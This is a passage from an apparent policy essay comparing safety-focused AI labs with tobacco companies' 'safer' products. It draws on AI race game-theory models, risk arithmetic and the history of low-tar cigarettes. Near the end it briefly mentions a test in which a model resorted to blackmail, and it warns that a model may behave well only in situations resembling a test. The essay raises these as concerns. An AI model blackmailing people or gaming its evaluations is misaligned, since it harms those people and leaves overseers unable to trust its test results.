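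The arithmetic supports him when one company is much riskier than the rest. Suppose four careful labs each have a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe and a fifth has a 10% chance, for a combined risk of about 13.5%. If the careful labs inspire one another to halve their risks and the fifth ignores them, the total falls only to about 11.8%. If a law instead cuts the fifth lab's risk alone to 2%, the total falls to about 5.9%. These numbers are also invented, and the last result depends on regulators being able to write and enforce such a law.

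*Technical AI safety research plausibly increases p doom*, a forum essay, goes further, arguing that good safety research can help put the most reckless labs in front. ("P doom" is shorthand for the probability that AI causes a catastrophe.) Suppose researchers show that a new safeguard is necessary, but no law requires it. Cautious labs adopt it and slow down, while reckless labs skip it and pull ahead. The leaders then attract more investment and use their better models to speed up their own research, so the gap grows. If the safeguard were legally enforced, it would slow every lab and give researchers time to solve the remaining problems.

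According to the essay, the claim that caution slows a lab down is perhaps the weakest premise. It probably holds for long tests, retraining after a failed check, or turning down a lucrative contract. But some safety work makes a product better. *AI Has Been A Race to the Bottom, Towards Alignment* (Rinehart, 2026) argues that the pressure to release new models has created strong incentives to build better alignment tools. Customers want a model that follows instructions, but they have less reason to pay for protection against a disaster that would mostly hurt other people. A legal minimum would matter most for that kind of protection.

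A published policy may also contain very little. xAI's first draft framework, in February 2025, was mostly placeholders, as *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* recounts, and the fuller version came six months after the company's own deadline. Governments had already tried to spread the practice. According to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, companies began publishing these policies in September 2023, and 16 of them committed to doing so at a summit in Seoul the following May. Some advocates of regulation want to bar companies from releasing a frontier model until an independent auditor has checked it against a binding standard.

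If the law sets no minimum safety standards, a careful lab bears the cost of its precautions alone and always has a reason to cut them back. The lab's effect on the law is then one of the most important things about it. Critics accuse Anthropic of lobbying to weaken some of the bills it might have supported.

Zarkesh sees a similar difficulty in pacing. OpenAI recently published its models' perplexity losses, which measure how well they predict text, and he calls this an olive branch because labs guard such figures closely. The figures could help labs agree on a measure of progress, but are only a rough guide to how much harm a model can do. OpenAI may also prefer a measure that favors itself. Zarkesh expects every lab to have a reasonable objection to any rule that would weaken its position, and he worries that Anthropic in particular will find it hard to trust its competitors enough to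 agree.

In tobacco, the corresponding proposal is to tax and regulate each product according to its risk. Suppose a heated product is one fifth as harmful as cigarettes. A government that taxes cigarettes at $5 a pack might tax the heated product at $1, so that smokers save money by switching. If it taxes both at $5, that incentive disappears. If it doesn't tax the heated product and lets companies advertise it freely, more people who have never smoked may take it up. Whether the same device reduces or increases harm could therefore depend on the rules.

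PMI wants lower taxes on these products too, which makes some health advocates suspicious of the idea. In March 2017 Israel's health ministry exempted IQOS from cigarette restrictions and tobacco tax. After health groups protested and went to court, the government announced in January 2018 that it would tax heated tobacco much like cigarettes.

A tax based on risk requires knowing the risk. Bialous and Glantz wrote in 2018 that no evidence yet confirmed the claim that heated tobacco was 90% to 95% less harmful than cigarettes. They wanted robust, independent proof before any company could claim reduced harm, and they wanted the ordinary tobacco rules to apply either way. Supporters of harm reduction worry that people will keep smoking while regulators wait for proof. Both sides want the law to steer the market, but they disagree about what it should do while the evidence is incomplete.

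### The facts in dispute

People who hold these positions weigh risks differently, but they also disagree about facts:

1. What would the industry have looked like without the entrant, and would someone else have taken its place?
2. When smokers moved to filtered and low-tar cigarettes, did they take in less of what was killing them?
3. Did people use the newer nicotine products in place of cigarettes, or on top of them, and how many users would otherwise have used nothing?
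4. Did the entrants keep their promises once keeping them became expensive?
5. Did rivals copy the entrant's precautions, or mainly try to catch up with its products?
6. Did the entrant make governments, scientists, workers and the public more willing to accept a dangerous industry?
7. Did it help to bring about stronger rules, or bend the rules in its own favor?

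## How to count the entrant's effect, and where tobacco and AI differ

Several of these disputed facts are inputs to one calculation. The entrant's effect depends on how many people or labs behave differently because of it, and how much risk each change adds or removes. Tobacco researchers have been doing this calculation for more than twenty years, and it is easier for tobacco than for AI.

### The calculation for a nicotine product

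The earlier example fixed the new product at one fifth the harm of smoking. Keep smoking at 1, but let the new product's harm vary and call it r. Say that 20 smokers switch to it completely, 15 people take it up who would never have smoked, and 5 take it up who would otherwise have quit nicotine altogether. Each switcher's harm falls by 1 − r, and each of the other 20 users adds r, so total harm changes by

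−20(1 − r) + 15r + 5r = 40r − 20.

If the product is a fifth as harmful as smoking (r = 0.2), the total falls by 12, the same as if 12 smokers had quit. At r = 0.5 the total doesn't change, and at r = 1 it rises by 20. These numbers are illustrative, but in general a product reduces harm when r is smaller than the share of its users who gave up cigarettes for it and would otherwise have kept smoking. Here that share is 20 out of 40. If PMI is right that 70% of its users have given up cigarettes, its products reduce harm at any r below 0.7, but only if all of those people would otherwise have kept smoking.

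*Observational studies of exposure to tobacco and nicotine products* explains that r should compare only the extra risk from each product, because people who use neither also get heart disease. If smoking tripled a person's risk of some illness and vaping raised it by 40%, the extra risks would be 200% and 40%, so r would be 0.2.

Researchers call the point where wider use exactly offsets lower risk the risk/use equilibrium. *Tobacco harm reduction* applies it to smokeless tobacco, the category that includes snus. If smokeless tobacco is 50 to 100 times less hazardous than smoking, it would need 50 to 100 times as many users to do as much damage. Matching the toll from America's 45 million smokers would take 2.3 to 4.5 billion users. This test is easy to pass, and a product that passes it can still add to the total toll. The stricter rule still favors a product that safe, since at r = 0.02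 only one user in 50 has to be a real switcher. The rule is harder to meet for heated tobacco, whose r is in dispute.

Dual use reduces the net benefit more than newcomers do, because each supposed switcher who smokes as much as before removes an expected health gain and adds a new risk. At r = 0.2, 12 such people among the 20 erase the entire benefit. Dual users who smoke less fall in between, depending on how much harm they avoid.

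The calculation overstates the product's harm by assuming that the 5 would-be quitters would have quit on the day they switched. Some advocates of harm reduction calculate that one more month of smoking does the average smoker more harm than a lifetime on a low-risk substitute. If so, a smoker who switches today may do better than one who quits next year.

The Institute of Medicine's *Clearing the Smoke* (2001), an American expert report on safer tobacco products, pointed out that definitions of harm reduction often consider the harm from a single product or to a single user rather than the health of the whole population.

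### The calculation for an AI lab

Suppose two labs are equally likely to be the first to reach some dangerous capability, and whichever gets there first has a 20% chance of causing a disaster. The total risk is then 20%. If a third lab enters with a 10% chance of causing a disaster should it get there first, and all three are equally likely to be first, the total risk falls to (20 + 20 + 10) / 3, or 16.7%, simply because the entrant takes the place of a more dangerous lab a third of the time.

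The entrant's effect on everyone's behavior can easily outweigh this. If its arrival makes the other two hurry, and that adds 5 percentage points to each one's risk, the total is back at 20%. If hurrying adds more than that, the world would have been safer without the entrant.

| Effect of the entrant | Each rival's risk | Entrant's risk | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| No entrant | 20% | n/a | 20% |
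| Rivals carry on as before | 20% | 10% | 16.7% |
| Rivals copy its caution | 15% | 10% | 13.3% |
| Rivals hurry | 25% | 10% | 20% |
| Everyone hurries, including the entrant | 25% | 15% | 21.7% |

Any risk that rivals remove by adopting the entrant's safeguards offsets an equal amount that they add by hurrying. If they add 5 points and remove 5, the total stays at 16.7%.

If the entrant hurries as much as its rivals do, its margin shrinks, and 3.3 points of extra risk at each lab are enough to cancel the benefit. This is a realistic worry, since a safety-branded lab can fall behind like any other. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that officials in a race between countries might tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control if falling behind a rival seemed unacceptable. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026)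 supports the concern with a behavioral experiment that used a simplified two-player race.

The entrant's benefit also depends on its chance of finishing first. With a 10% chance, it displaces little of its rivals' risk, and the benefit disappears if haste raises each rival's risk by about 1.1 percentage points. With a 50% chance, it takes an increase of 10 points to cancel the benefit. This supports Anthropic's view that a careful lab has to be at the frontier, although a lab that fights for first place presumably makes its rivals hurry more.

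All of this assumes that only the first lab to reach the capability can cause a disaster. If every lab eventually reaches it and can cause a disaster independently, as in the earlier example of five labs, the careful newcomer raises the combined risk from 36% to 42.4% if its rivals don't change. The same lab therefore looks helpful or harmful depending on what happens after the first lab succeeds. The table is a fair guide if the first lab's AI helps the world defend itself against later ones, but it is much too favorable to the entrant if each new system brings the danger back.

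### Why extra teams can raise the danger

The amount of haste in the table is an assumption. Game theorists have tried to derive that amount from what the competitors want. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a short model that later researchers have extended.

Several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each has a random capability between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety. The highest score wins, and the winner's AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. The larger μ is, the more the race depends on capability rather than on cutting corners. A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI works, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success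 is as bad as a disaster.

Consider teams that know nobody's capability, not even their own. A team that trims its safety slightly raises its chance of winning by the size of the cut divided by μ, and winning in a rival's place is worth s × e to it. The cost is a greater risk of disaster in the cases where it would have won anyway, which is one case in n if there are n teams. The team stops cutting when the gain equals the cost, at

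s = μ / (e × n),

or at complete safety if the formula gives more than 1. Adding teams lowers s because each team was less likely to win in the first place. It therefore has less to lose by making its own AI more dangerous, while getting ahead is as valuable as before.

Armstrong and colleagues also solved the model for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. With μ = 2 and e = 1, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

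| Number of teams | Teams know nothing | Teams know their own capability | Teams know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 3 | 33% | 50% | 53% |
| 5 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Knowledge of capabilities is dangerous here because teams can use it to judge when taking a risk might help them win. A team that knows it is weak skips precautions to have any chance. When every team's capability is public, the leader can be careful without risking its lead only if the runner-up is far behind, and two teams that know they are nearly level both have a reason to drop their precautions.

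Adding teams can lower the risk, contrary to the general rule, when teams know only their own capability and capability matters a great deal. Only weak teams then take big risks, and a weak team rarely wins in a crowded field. With μ = 5 and e = 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 3% to 1.3%.

All teams in the model have the same preferences, so adding one does not show the effect of a safety-branded entrant. A team that cared more about safety would choose a higher s, score lower and win less often, unless it was also more capable than its rivals. The careful lab in the earlier calculation has an equal chance of winning, so it must have some advantage that offsets its caution.

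In the model, each unit of safety also takes away one unit of speed, which is too pessimistic if some safety work makes a better product. The teams choose once and can't watch each other, respond or make agreements. The risk also depends heavily on enmity (e). For three teams that know nothing, lowering e from 1 to 0.5 cuts the risk from 33% to zero. This is awkward for Anthropic, given the distrust of other labs that Zarkesh describes.

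### Models in which labs can respond to each other

The result about information weakens when luck helps decide the winner. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2024), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, modeled two states racing for a military technology, where the weaker one sometimes wins. They found that making capabilities public is more dangerous than keeping them private only when a small lead almost guarantees victory. Otherwise, competitors who learn that they are far apart reduce their risk-taking by more than evenly matched ones increase theirs. Emery-Xu and colleagues give the example of Einstein, who later said he would have done nothing for the atomic bomb had he known that Germany would fail to build one.

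They also dropped the assumption that only the winner's precautions matter. The more the loser's precautions matter, the more dangerous the race becomes, because each side loses speed by being cautious while its rival shares the benefit.

*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models a different kind of information, whether each of two firms can see that the other has stopped. Each advance risks a disaster that ends both businesses, and past a certain level of danger each firm would rather stop if the other does. When both can see a stop immediately, the firm that stops first knows the other will follow, so the race ends by a definite point. When news of a stop arrives slowly, they may race until disaster strikes. If each firm thinks it likely enough that the other will never stop, every equilibrium of the model ends in disaster. Faster monitoring doesn't always help, because a firm that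 can quickly confirm a rival's stop may prefer to wait for the rival to stop first.

A safety-branded lab could do a lot of good in that situation if its rivals believed it would stop, but it could do harm if its warnings about them convinced everyone that no lab would stop.

The closest model of such an entrant is in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026). Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can match people across most mental work. In the model, firms divide their resources between speed and safety, and adding firms increases both speed and danger. Beyond a certain number, firms keep racing even though they expect reaching AGI to leave them worse off. In an article by her university's policy school, UChicago Harris (2026), Dziuda explains that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win.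 But if one firm can convincingly commit to caution, its rivals slow down too, and a public project that puts safety first can have the same effect.

This favors Anthropic's argument if the company can convince rivals that it will hold a model back. That condition is hard to meet, because a company that needs its next model to sell has more trouble convincing rivals than a government project, which can go slowly without losing investors.

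Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, estimates how far rivals might follow. The paper models three labs that can already use AI to automate machine learning engineering and are competing to build AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab chooses how much of its computing power to devote to making its models more capable. When the labs race, they devote 50%, reach the goal in 18 months and run a 75% risk of catastrophe. A rule holding all three to the pace that is best for them jointly would extend the time to 69 months and cut the risk to about 6%.

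The gap is so large because a lab that arrives a month earlier keeps the whole gain but counts only a third of the danger it adds. Under the common rule, a month's delay is worthwhile if it lowers the accumulated hazard by at least 0.0025. When risks are small, accumulated hazard is close to a probability. A racing lab requires a reduction of about 0.083. Ordinary impatience for profits accounts for 0.0025 of that, and the uncounted danger for another 0.005. Nearly all the rest comes from the chance to take the prize from a rival.

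If one lab slows to the joint pace on its own, the other two only cut the share of computing power they spend on research from 50% to 35%. Overall risk falls to 57%, achieving 27% of the reduction that the common rule would. These figures describe a scenario and aren't forecasts, and Gan took the 75% from another group's worked example. Rivals also might not slow down at all. After a small act of restraint, they slow down if the prize is large compared with the rest of their business, and speed up if it is small.

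Gan also finds that the risk rises with the number of racing labs, from 53% with two to 81% with four. In these figures, the industry's danger at any given pace doesn't depend on the number of labs, so the increase comes entirely from labs racing harder. If each additional lab adds its own danger, individual labs may slow down as the field grows, but the total risk still rises in every case Gan calculated.

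The models differ on whether better safety research speeds labs up or slows them down, which matters for a lab that hopes to help by publishing its methods. In Gan's model, making safety research 25% more productive would cut the risk from 75% to 63% if labs kept the same pace, but they speed up, so the risk falls only to 66%. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), where two firms can pause while safety catches up, faster safety progress makes them more likely to pause. Even in Gan's model, faster racing cancels only about a quarter to a third of the gain, so the research is still worth doing.

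### Who bears the harm, and who can measure it

Smokers bear most of the harm from cigarettes, so someone who switches to snus benefits whatever other smokers do and has a personal reason to switch. But a customer who moves to the most careful AI lab is still exposed to a disaster at any of the others. Customers will therefore push AI companies toward safety less than the tobacco record suggests, at least against catastrophes. For the same reason, Anthropic's case, unlike PMI's, depends on changing its rivals.

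But an AI executive can't avoid an AI catastrophe the way a tobacco executive can avoid smoking. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that this shared danger doesn't make AI companies more willing to hold back, however large the catastrophe. A catastrophe would harm the winner and loser equally, so only the prize matters when a developer chooses between going first and letting a rival go first. This reasoning holds if the developer is sure that somebody will go ahead. If stopping would lead the rival to stop too, as it can in Fudenberg and Koh's model, the shared danger is a strong reason to stop. Tobacco history may therefore understate how willing AI companies would be to accept limits that bind everyone.

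The evidence for the two risks is also very different. *A science-based product regulation* cites a World Health Organization figure of more than 7 million tobacco deaths a year, and researchers can follow smokers and switchers for decades to see who falls ill. For AI, Gan collects estimates of the probability of catastrophe, which range from medians of 5% to 10% in surveys of researchers to as high as 75%. Anthropic said in 2023 only that its picture of transformative AI was "plausible enough that it cannot be confidently dismissed." Nobody has measured the 20% and 10% used in the calculation above, or shown that a careful lab is half as dangerous as a careless one.

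This makes an AI company's claim to be safer harder to believe than a tobacco company's. A false claim about a cigarette eventually shows up in death figures, after great harm, but there may be no such chance to correct a mistake about advanced AI. The same uncertainty should also make critics less sure that Anthropic has made the world more dangerous.

Both calculations leave out benefits, and the omission matters more for AI. Some forum writers have discussed how someone should value a year's delay if they care only about people alive today and expect advanced AI to prevent most deaths from aging and disease. Roughly 1% of those people die each year, so someone with these views would want the delay to cut extinction risk by at least a percentage point. Anyone who also counts future generations would accept a much longer delay. Cigarettes offer no comparable benefit, so the comparison with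 tobacco may make faster AI development look more clearly harmful than it is.

### What kind of firm, and what kind of product

An AI lab's progress can make its rivals' models more powerful, through published research, staff who change jobs, or distillation, whereas PMI's sales of IQOS devices don't make other companies' cigarettes deadlier. Because tobacco has no real counterpart to this acceleration, even a tobacco company with an excellent record would be weak evidence that a safety-branded AI lab does no harm. However, safety methods spread between AI labs by the same routes, so the tobacco comparison may understate that benefit too.

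Sharing capability research doesn't have to speed up a race. In Gan's model, if all labs published their capability findings immediately, they would slow to the pace they would choose jointly, because none could get ahead. Actual labs publish late and keep much of their research secret. Their findings also reach foreign competitors, which the model leaves out.

PMI was already selling cigarettes when it began to promise something safer, while Anthropic was a new firm. PMI gains if its newer products help hold off rules that threaten Marlboro. Anthropic had no older business to protect in 2021, so one of the main reasons for suspecting tobacco companies didn't apply to it. But IQOS didn't add another cigarette maker to the market, and Anthropic's founding did add another frontier lab. Comparing Anthropic with PMI therefore overstates the reasons to doubt its motives and understates the competition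 it created. Juul is a closer match for Anthropic's early years. Now that Anthropic has large sales and public shareholders, PMI's incentives are becoming more relevant to it.

The products differ as well. A snus user inhales no smoke at all. Claude and its main competitors are all large general-purpose models, and a safer lab may sell much the same thing, made with more care in testing, training and deciding what to release. In that respect it resembles the maker of a filter cigarette more than the maker of snus. This counts against the lab, because the difference in risk could be small and customers would have trouble seeing it. Similarity may also make the race worse. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, find that the more closely related firms' technologies are, the more likely competition is to cause premature releases. (They also describe the opposite problem,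 in which firms hold back too long so that they can learn from a rival's experience.)

Being careful may reduce harm more in AI than in tobacco, because cigarette smoke is unsafe to inhale however carefully the cigarette is made. If Amodei is right that the chance of an AI disaster depends on how developers train and safeguard their models, two similar AI products could carry very different risks.

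### Safety researchers and tobacco scientists

Participants in a forum dispute about Anthropic's research fellowship compared AI safety researchers with scientists who worked on "cigarette safety" at a tobacco company. The dispute was partly about "safetywashing," a term modeled on greenwashing. The term's meaning was also disputed, but it broadly refers to safety-themed work that serves the company's interests more than it reduces the danger.

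One defender, who knew many of the researchers involved, thought the comparison was unfair. Tobacco companies didn't generally hire from a community that already feared cigarettes, while many of the fellowship's mentors had worried about AI for years before they joined a lab. The defender thought that if some of their work was harmful, the simplest explanation was an honest mistake. The defender also thought that if researchers were knowingly making dangerous work look safe, some would have quit and said so.

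A critic answered that nobody had to be lying. Statisticians at tobacco companies had probably also trained under honest professors, and then found ways to see their own work as good. With billions of dollars at stake, incentives can shape which questions people ask without anyone noticing. The critic added that many of the fellows were new to the safety community, and that silence from former colleagues proved little, partly because Anthropic had asked some people to sign agreements that restricted criticism. (By the critic's own account, the company had said it didn't plan to enforce them.)

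Some evidence suggests that companies filter research this way. In Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity*, a former OpenAI employee describes an "enormous apparatus" of policy, communications and legal staff who searched papers for unflattering implications. The employee says this influenced which projects people were willing to start. This is one anonymous account of a different company, but it explains how sincere researchers could produce work that flatters their employer.

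The researchers' histories make Anthropic look better than the tobacco comparison suggests. But the comparison still applies to the pressure on what they study and publish, which good intentions don't remove. Results that embarrass the company that publishes them therefore deserve extra weight. Anthropic's blackmail test produced one such result, although the embarrassment was easier to bear because rivals shared it.

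## Filters and low-tar cigarettes, 1950s to 2010

In 1950 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices advertising, found that moderate smoking was "not appreciably harmful" to healthy people who were used to it. That same year, two careful studies found that people with lung cancer were more likely than others to smoke cigarettes. In 1953 researchers caused cancer in mice by painting tobacco tar on their skin. By the end of 1954 all six large American cigarette makers were selling filter brands, and smokers bought them hoping to avoid cancer.

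### Fear advertising and the tar derby

Lorillard, which had about 6% of the market, introduced Kent in 1952. In early tests, Kent gave off roughly half as much tar as the leading brands. Lorillard promised "real health protection" and showed the dark stain that smoke left on the filter in television demonstrations. Philip Morris advertised that its brand "takes the fear out of smoking." The economist John Calfee points out in *Cigarette Advertising, Health Information and Regulation Before 1970* (1985) that all four smaller companies used this "fear advertising," while the two largest, with 59% of sales between them, avoided it.

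Market share explains why. Suppose a campaign wins its sponsor two percentage points of the market but scares off enough smokers to cut total cigarette sales by 6%. A firm that starts with 6 of every 100 cigarettes sold ends up with 8% of 94, or about 7.5. A firm that starts with 35 ends up with 37% of 94, or about 34.8, so its own campaign reduces its sales.

Fear advertising faded in the second half of 1954. That September the FTC began circulating guidelines that barred references to throats, lungs and doctors, as well as tar claims without scientific proof. Companies could still advertise that a cigarette had a filter, but not how well the filter worked, so they had little reason to make it work well. Filter brands grew from 10% of the market in 1954 to about 35% in 1957, while many filters got worse. Kent's tar had risen sixfold by 1955, and by 1957 Kent had more tar than Old Gold, Lorillard's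 unfiltered brand.

*Consumer Reports* and *Reader's Digest* published new test results in 1957, just as health experts began saying that less tar would probably mean less cancer. The companies then competed to advertise the lowest figures, in what became known as the tar derby. The average nicotine yield fell from 2.76 milligrams per cigarette in 1957 to 1.82 in 1959, and tar probably fell roughly in proportion. Calfee estimates that perhaps half of the improvement in cigarettes over three decades came in those few years.

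The FTC ended the derby. Late in 1959 it told the companies that it would treat any tar figure as a health claim and require evidence that lower tar reduced disease. Lung cancer takes so long to develop that nobody could have produced it for many years. In February 1960 all six companies agreed to drop the figures from their advertising. When *Reader's Digest* tested filter cigarettes again in 1963, it found almost no change since 1961.

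A 1996 report from the National Cancer Institute describes the companies' claims during the tar derby as inconsistent and impossible for smokers to compare. A decade earlier, Calfee had a higher opinion of the figures because they mostly came from established laboratories.

The FTC reversed itself in 1966, partly at the urging of the American Cancer Society. It began publishing its own tar ratings in 1967, and in 1970 the companies agreed to print them in their advertisements. Brands rated at about 15 milligrams of tar or less came to be called "light," and those below about 6 "ultra-light." The average rating fell from 21.6 milligrams in 1968 to 12.0 in 1997.

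### Why smokers didn't get less tar

The ratings came from a machine that took a two-second, 35-milliliter puff once a minute until the cigarette burned down to a set length. Industry researchers had chosen the puff settings arbitrarily in the 1930s. The National Cancer Institute's *Risks Associated with Smoking Cigarettes with Low Machine-Measured Yields of Tar* (2001), usually called Monograph 13, explains how a company could lower a cigarette's rating without removing much from the cigarette. Faster-burning paper meant the machine took fewer puffs. A longer paper wrap around the filter made the machine stop sooner, leaving tobacco that a person could still smoke. The most important change was punching tiny vent holes in the filter, which let in air and diluted each puff.

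But smokers wanted their usual dose of nicotine. They could get it by taking bigger or more frequent puffs, inhaling more deeply, covering the vent holes with their lips or fingers, or smoking more cigarettes. Researchers call this compensation. Smoke contains tar and nicotine in a fairly fixed ratio, so smokers who made up the missing nicotine also took in the missing tar.

Many smokers could cancel out the vents without noticing any effort. If a fraction d of each puff is air from the vents, a smoker needs a puff of 35 / (1 − d) milliliters to get as much smoke as from an undiluted 35-milliliter puff. Marlboro Lights, the best-selling light brand, drew in about 23% air, so the smoker needed a puff of about 45 milliliters. Across 32 studies, people averaged 43 milliliters anyway, and they puffed about every 34 seconds rather than once a minute.

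Smokers had more trouble offsetting the dilution in the most heavily ventilated brands. A puff from a Carlton 100 was 83% air, so offsetting it with a bigger puff would have taken an impractical 206 milliliters. Smokers could still puff more often or block the holes. On one 4-milligram cigarette, covering half the holes raised the machine's tar reading by 60%, and covering all of them nearly tripled it. On Marlboro Lights, covering the holes made no measurable difference to smokers' carbon monoxide intake, presumably because the vents diluted the smoke so little. In a Philip Morris study, one smoker drew nearly 1,400 milliliters of smoke from a Carlton, almost five times what the machine would have drawn.

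Brands rated at only 0.1 milligrams of nicotine contained 8.7 to 11.2 milligrams in their tobacco, about the same as the average American cigarette. Smokers could therefore get more than the rated amount by puffing harder.

Researchers long disagreed about how fully smokers compensated. Calfee reviewed the research in 1985 and thought that compensation was usually incomplete and that the highest-rated brands might still deliver two or three times as much as the lowest. But many of the experiments had assigned people a new brand for a short time, and smokers compensate more as they get used to a cigarette. By 2001 the National Cancer Institute had concluded that smokers who switched by choice appeared to compensate completely for the lost nicotine. In the general population, a brand's nicotine rating had little or no relationship to its smokers' blood levels of cotinine, which the body makes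 from nicotine.

### What happened to smokers' health

Early studies in several populations found that people who smoked filtered or low-tar cigarettes had less lung cancer than other smokers. The National Cancer Institute gives two reasons to doubt that the cigarettes caused the difference. People who chose these brands tended to worry more about their health, so they may have been more likely to cut down or quit later. Many researchers also compared people who smoked the same number of cigarettes a day. If switching to a low-tar brand led someone to smoke 25 a day instead of 20, this method left out the harm from the extra five.

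The American Cancer Society began two very large studies, one in 1959 and one in 1982. Smokers in the second study used cigarettes with much lower tar ratings but had a higher risk of lung cancer, even after researchers adjusted for how much and how long they had smoked. Monograph 13 concludes that the evidence doesn't indicate any public-health benefit from fifty years of changes to cigarettes. This conclusion is weaker than proof that there was no benefit, because the monograph puts the burden of proof on anyone who claims one. It also leaves open whether younger smokers who had used only low-tar brands would do better.

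The Surgeon General's *Cancer*, a chapter of the US government's 2014 report on smoking, likewise finds that low-tar cigarettes don't reduce the risk of lung cancer. The report also finds that changes in the design and composition of cigarettes since the 1950s have increased smokers' risk of adenocarcinoma, a lung cancer that often grows in the outer parts of the lung. Since 1959, the risk of lung cancer has doubled for male smokers and risen tenfold for female smokers but stayed about the same for people who never smoked, according to the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids' *New Surgeon General's Report Shows*. Part of the increase among women is probably due to longer and heavier smoking.

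*Diagnosing Lung Cancer*, a medical review, describes how the new designs could have caused this. Filters let smaller particles through and smokers inhale more deeply to compensate, so more of the smoke reaches the outer lung. Cigarette smoke also began to contain more nitrosamines, chemicals that tend to cause adenocarcinoma in animals.

The evidence on filters is mixed. *Filter cigarette smoking and lung cancer risk*, a Japanese study of 356 male smokers with lung cancer and 162 without it, found less lung cancer overall among men who had only ever smoked filtered cigarettes. But those under 54 had more adenocarcinoma and less squamous cell carcinoma, the other main type. Filters may therefore have reduced one type of lung cancer while increasing another, but the study is small, and the Surgeon General did not conclude that filters alone were to blame.

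For light cigarettes, r in the earlier calculation (a new product's harm as a share of smoking's) was probably close to 1. A smoker who switched gained almost nothing, and one who switched instead of quitting gave up nearly the whole benefit of quitting. The National Cancer Institute found that companies aimed these brands at people who were thinking of quitting, and that many smokers chose them as a safer option or a step toward stopping. This is good evidence of what the companies intended and what smokers believed, but it doesn't show how many switchers would otherwise have quit, since smokers worried enough to switch may also have been unusually likely to stop.

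### What the companies knew

A Philip Morris memo from 1961 shows that the company expected smokers to make up for lost nicotine. In 1975 its researchers compared Marlboro with Marlboro Lights and found that people got the same amounts of tar and nicotine from both.

Companies had also investigated ways to make smoke less toxic, such as filters that removed particular poisons and tobacco treated with palladium to reduce carcinogens. None reached the market with scientific proof that it reduced harm to smokers. The National Cancer Institute blames the industry's denial that cigarettes caused disease, which made it hard to advertise anything as safer, as it had with the early heated products.

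In August 2006 federal judge Gladys Kessler ruled against the major companies in a civil racketeering case that the government had brought in 1999. She found that the companies had known for decades that smokers compensated and that light cigarettes had no clear health benefit, but had marketed them as less harmful to keep people smoking (Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids, 2016). The companies argued that the FTC had authorized their claims, but the courts agreed with the government that the FTC had approved only the tar and nicotine figures.

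Kessler ordered the companies to publish corrections and, as CancerNetwork's *Big Tobacco Conspired to Lie About Smoking Risks* reports, to stop using words such as "light," "mild" and "low tar." Philip Morris and its parent, Altria, said that neither the law nor the evidence supported the ruling, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Big Tobacco Is Guilty of Conspiracy*. Appeals delayed the order. "Light" and "mild" came off American packs in 2010 under a law Congress passed in 2009. The newspaper and television corrections didn't run until 2017 and 2018, according to the American Lung Association's *The Gavel that Unraveled the Tobacco Industry*.

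### Did ending the health claims help the industry?

Calfee, in *The Ghost of Cigarette Advertising Past*, a 1986 article, argues that regulators rescued the industry from itself. Each small company that advertised its own brand as safer also reminded everyone that smoking was dangerous. When the FTC stopped this, cigarette advertising turned to taste and pleasure, and total sales recovered. His figures for sales per person let us check the argument:

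| Period | What was happening | Change in sales per person |
|---|---|---|
| 1953 | Cancer news and fear advertising | −2.8% |
| 1954 | More cancer news; fear advertising fades late in the year | −6.1% |
| 1957–59 | Stronger cancer evidence and the tar derby | Rapid growth |
| 1964 | First Surgeon General's report on smoking | −3.5% |
| 1965 | Law requiring warning labels | +1.5% |
| 1968–69 | Anti-smoking messages on television | −6.8% over two years |

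The 1954 drop in sales was the largest in any year from the Depression until 1983, when the federal cigarette tax doubled. The cancer evidence was much stronger in 1964, but sales fell less, which suggests that the companies' own advertising made the earlier scare worse. The decline of 1968–69 also fits the idea that repeated public reminders reduce smoking. However, the cancer news was new in 1953 and came at the same time as the advertising, so nobody can cleanly separate their effects. Many of the most easily frightened smokers may also have quit before 1964.

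Solow (2001), in *Exorcising the Ghost of Cigarette Advertising Past*, agrees that fear advertising was partly responsible for the decline in sales. He concludes from company documents and the content of the advertisements that the companies colluded to end it, and that the FTC's guidelines weren't the cause. This weakens Calfee's case against the FTC but strengthens Calfee's claim that silence about health was good for the industry, since the companies would hardly have colluded to stop advertising that helped them all.

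Cigarette sales per person grew quickly during the tar derby, when companies advertised tar figures, so the 1960 agreement didn't rescue a shrinking market. Low tar figures may have reassured smokers more than they frightened them. The agreement did make it harder for smaller companies to sell their new low-tar brands, and observers at the time expected the two largest companies to benefit.

### When companies compete on a rating

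Calfee also considers the tar derby a breakthrough for public health, citing studies that linked lower tar to fewer lung cancer deaths. Monograph 13 makes this much harder to accept. His view is still partly defensible, because the reductions of the late 1950s came mostly from changes to the tobacco and from filters that trapped particles, which were harder than vents for smokers to offset by taking bigger puffs. But nicotine fell too, which gave smokers a reason to compensate, and the evidence doesn't settle whether this early round saved lives.

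In later decades, competition favored cigarettes that had low tar ratings in machine tests but still gave smokers their nicotine. When a company actually reduced the dose, smokers abandoned the brand. Tar ratings kept falling because companies could lower them without losing customers. A more honest company would have faced the same problem, because its customers would have been just as addicted.

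AI safety tests could have a similar problem. Anthropic says Claude no longer resorts to blackmail in the test described earlier, but that result can't show whether the company removed a dangerous tendency or whether the model only behaves well in situations resembling the test. Tobacco researchers exposed the problem with tar ratings by measuring what was in smokers' blood. The equivalent for AI would be for someone, preferably not the model's maker, to compare its test results with its behavior in ordinary use.

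## Whether newer nicotine products replaced cigarettes or added to them

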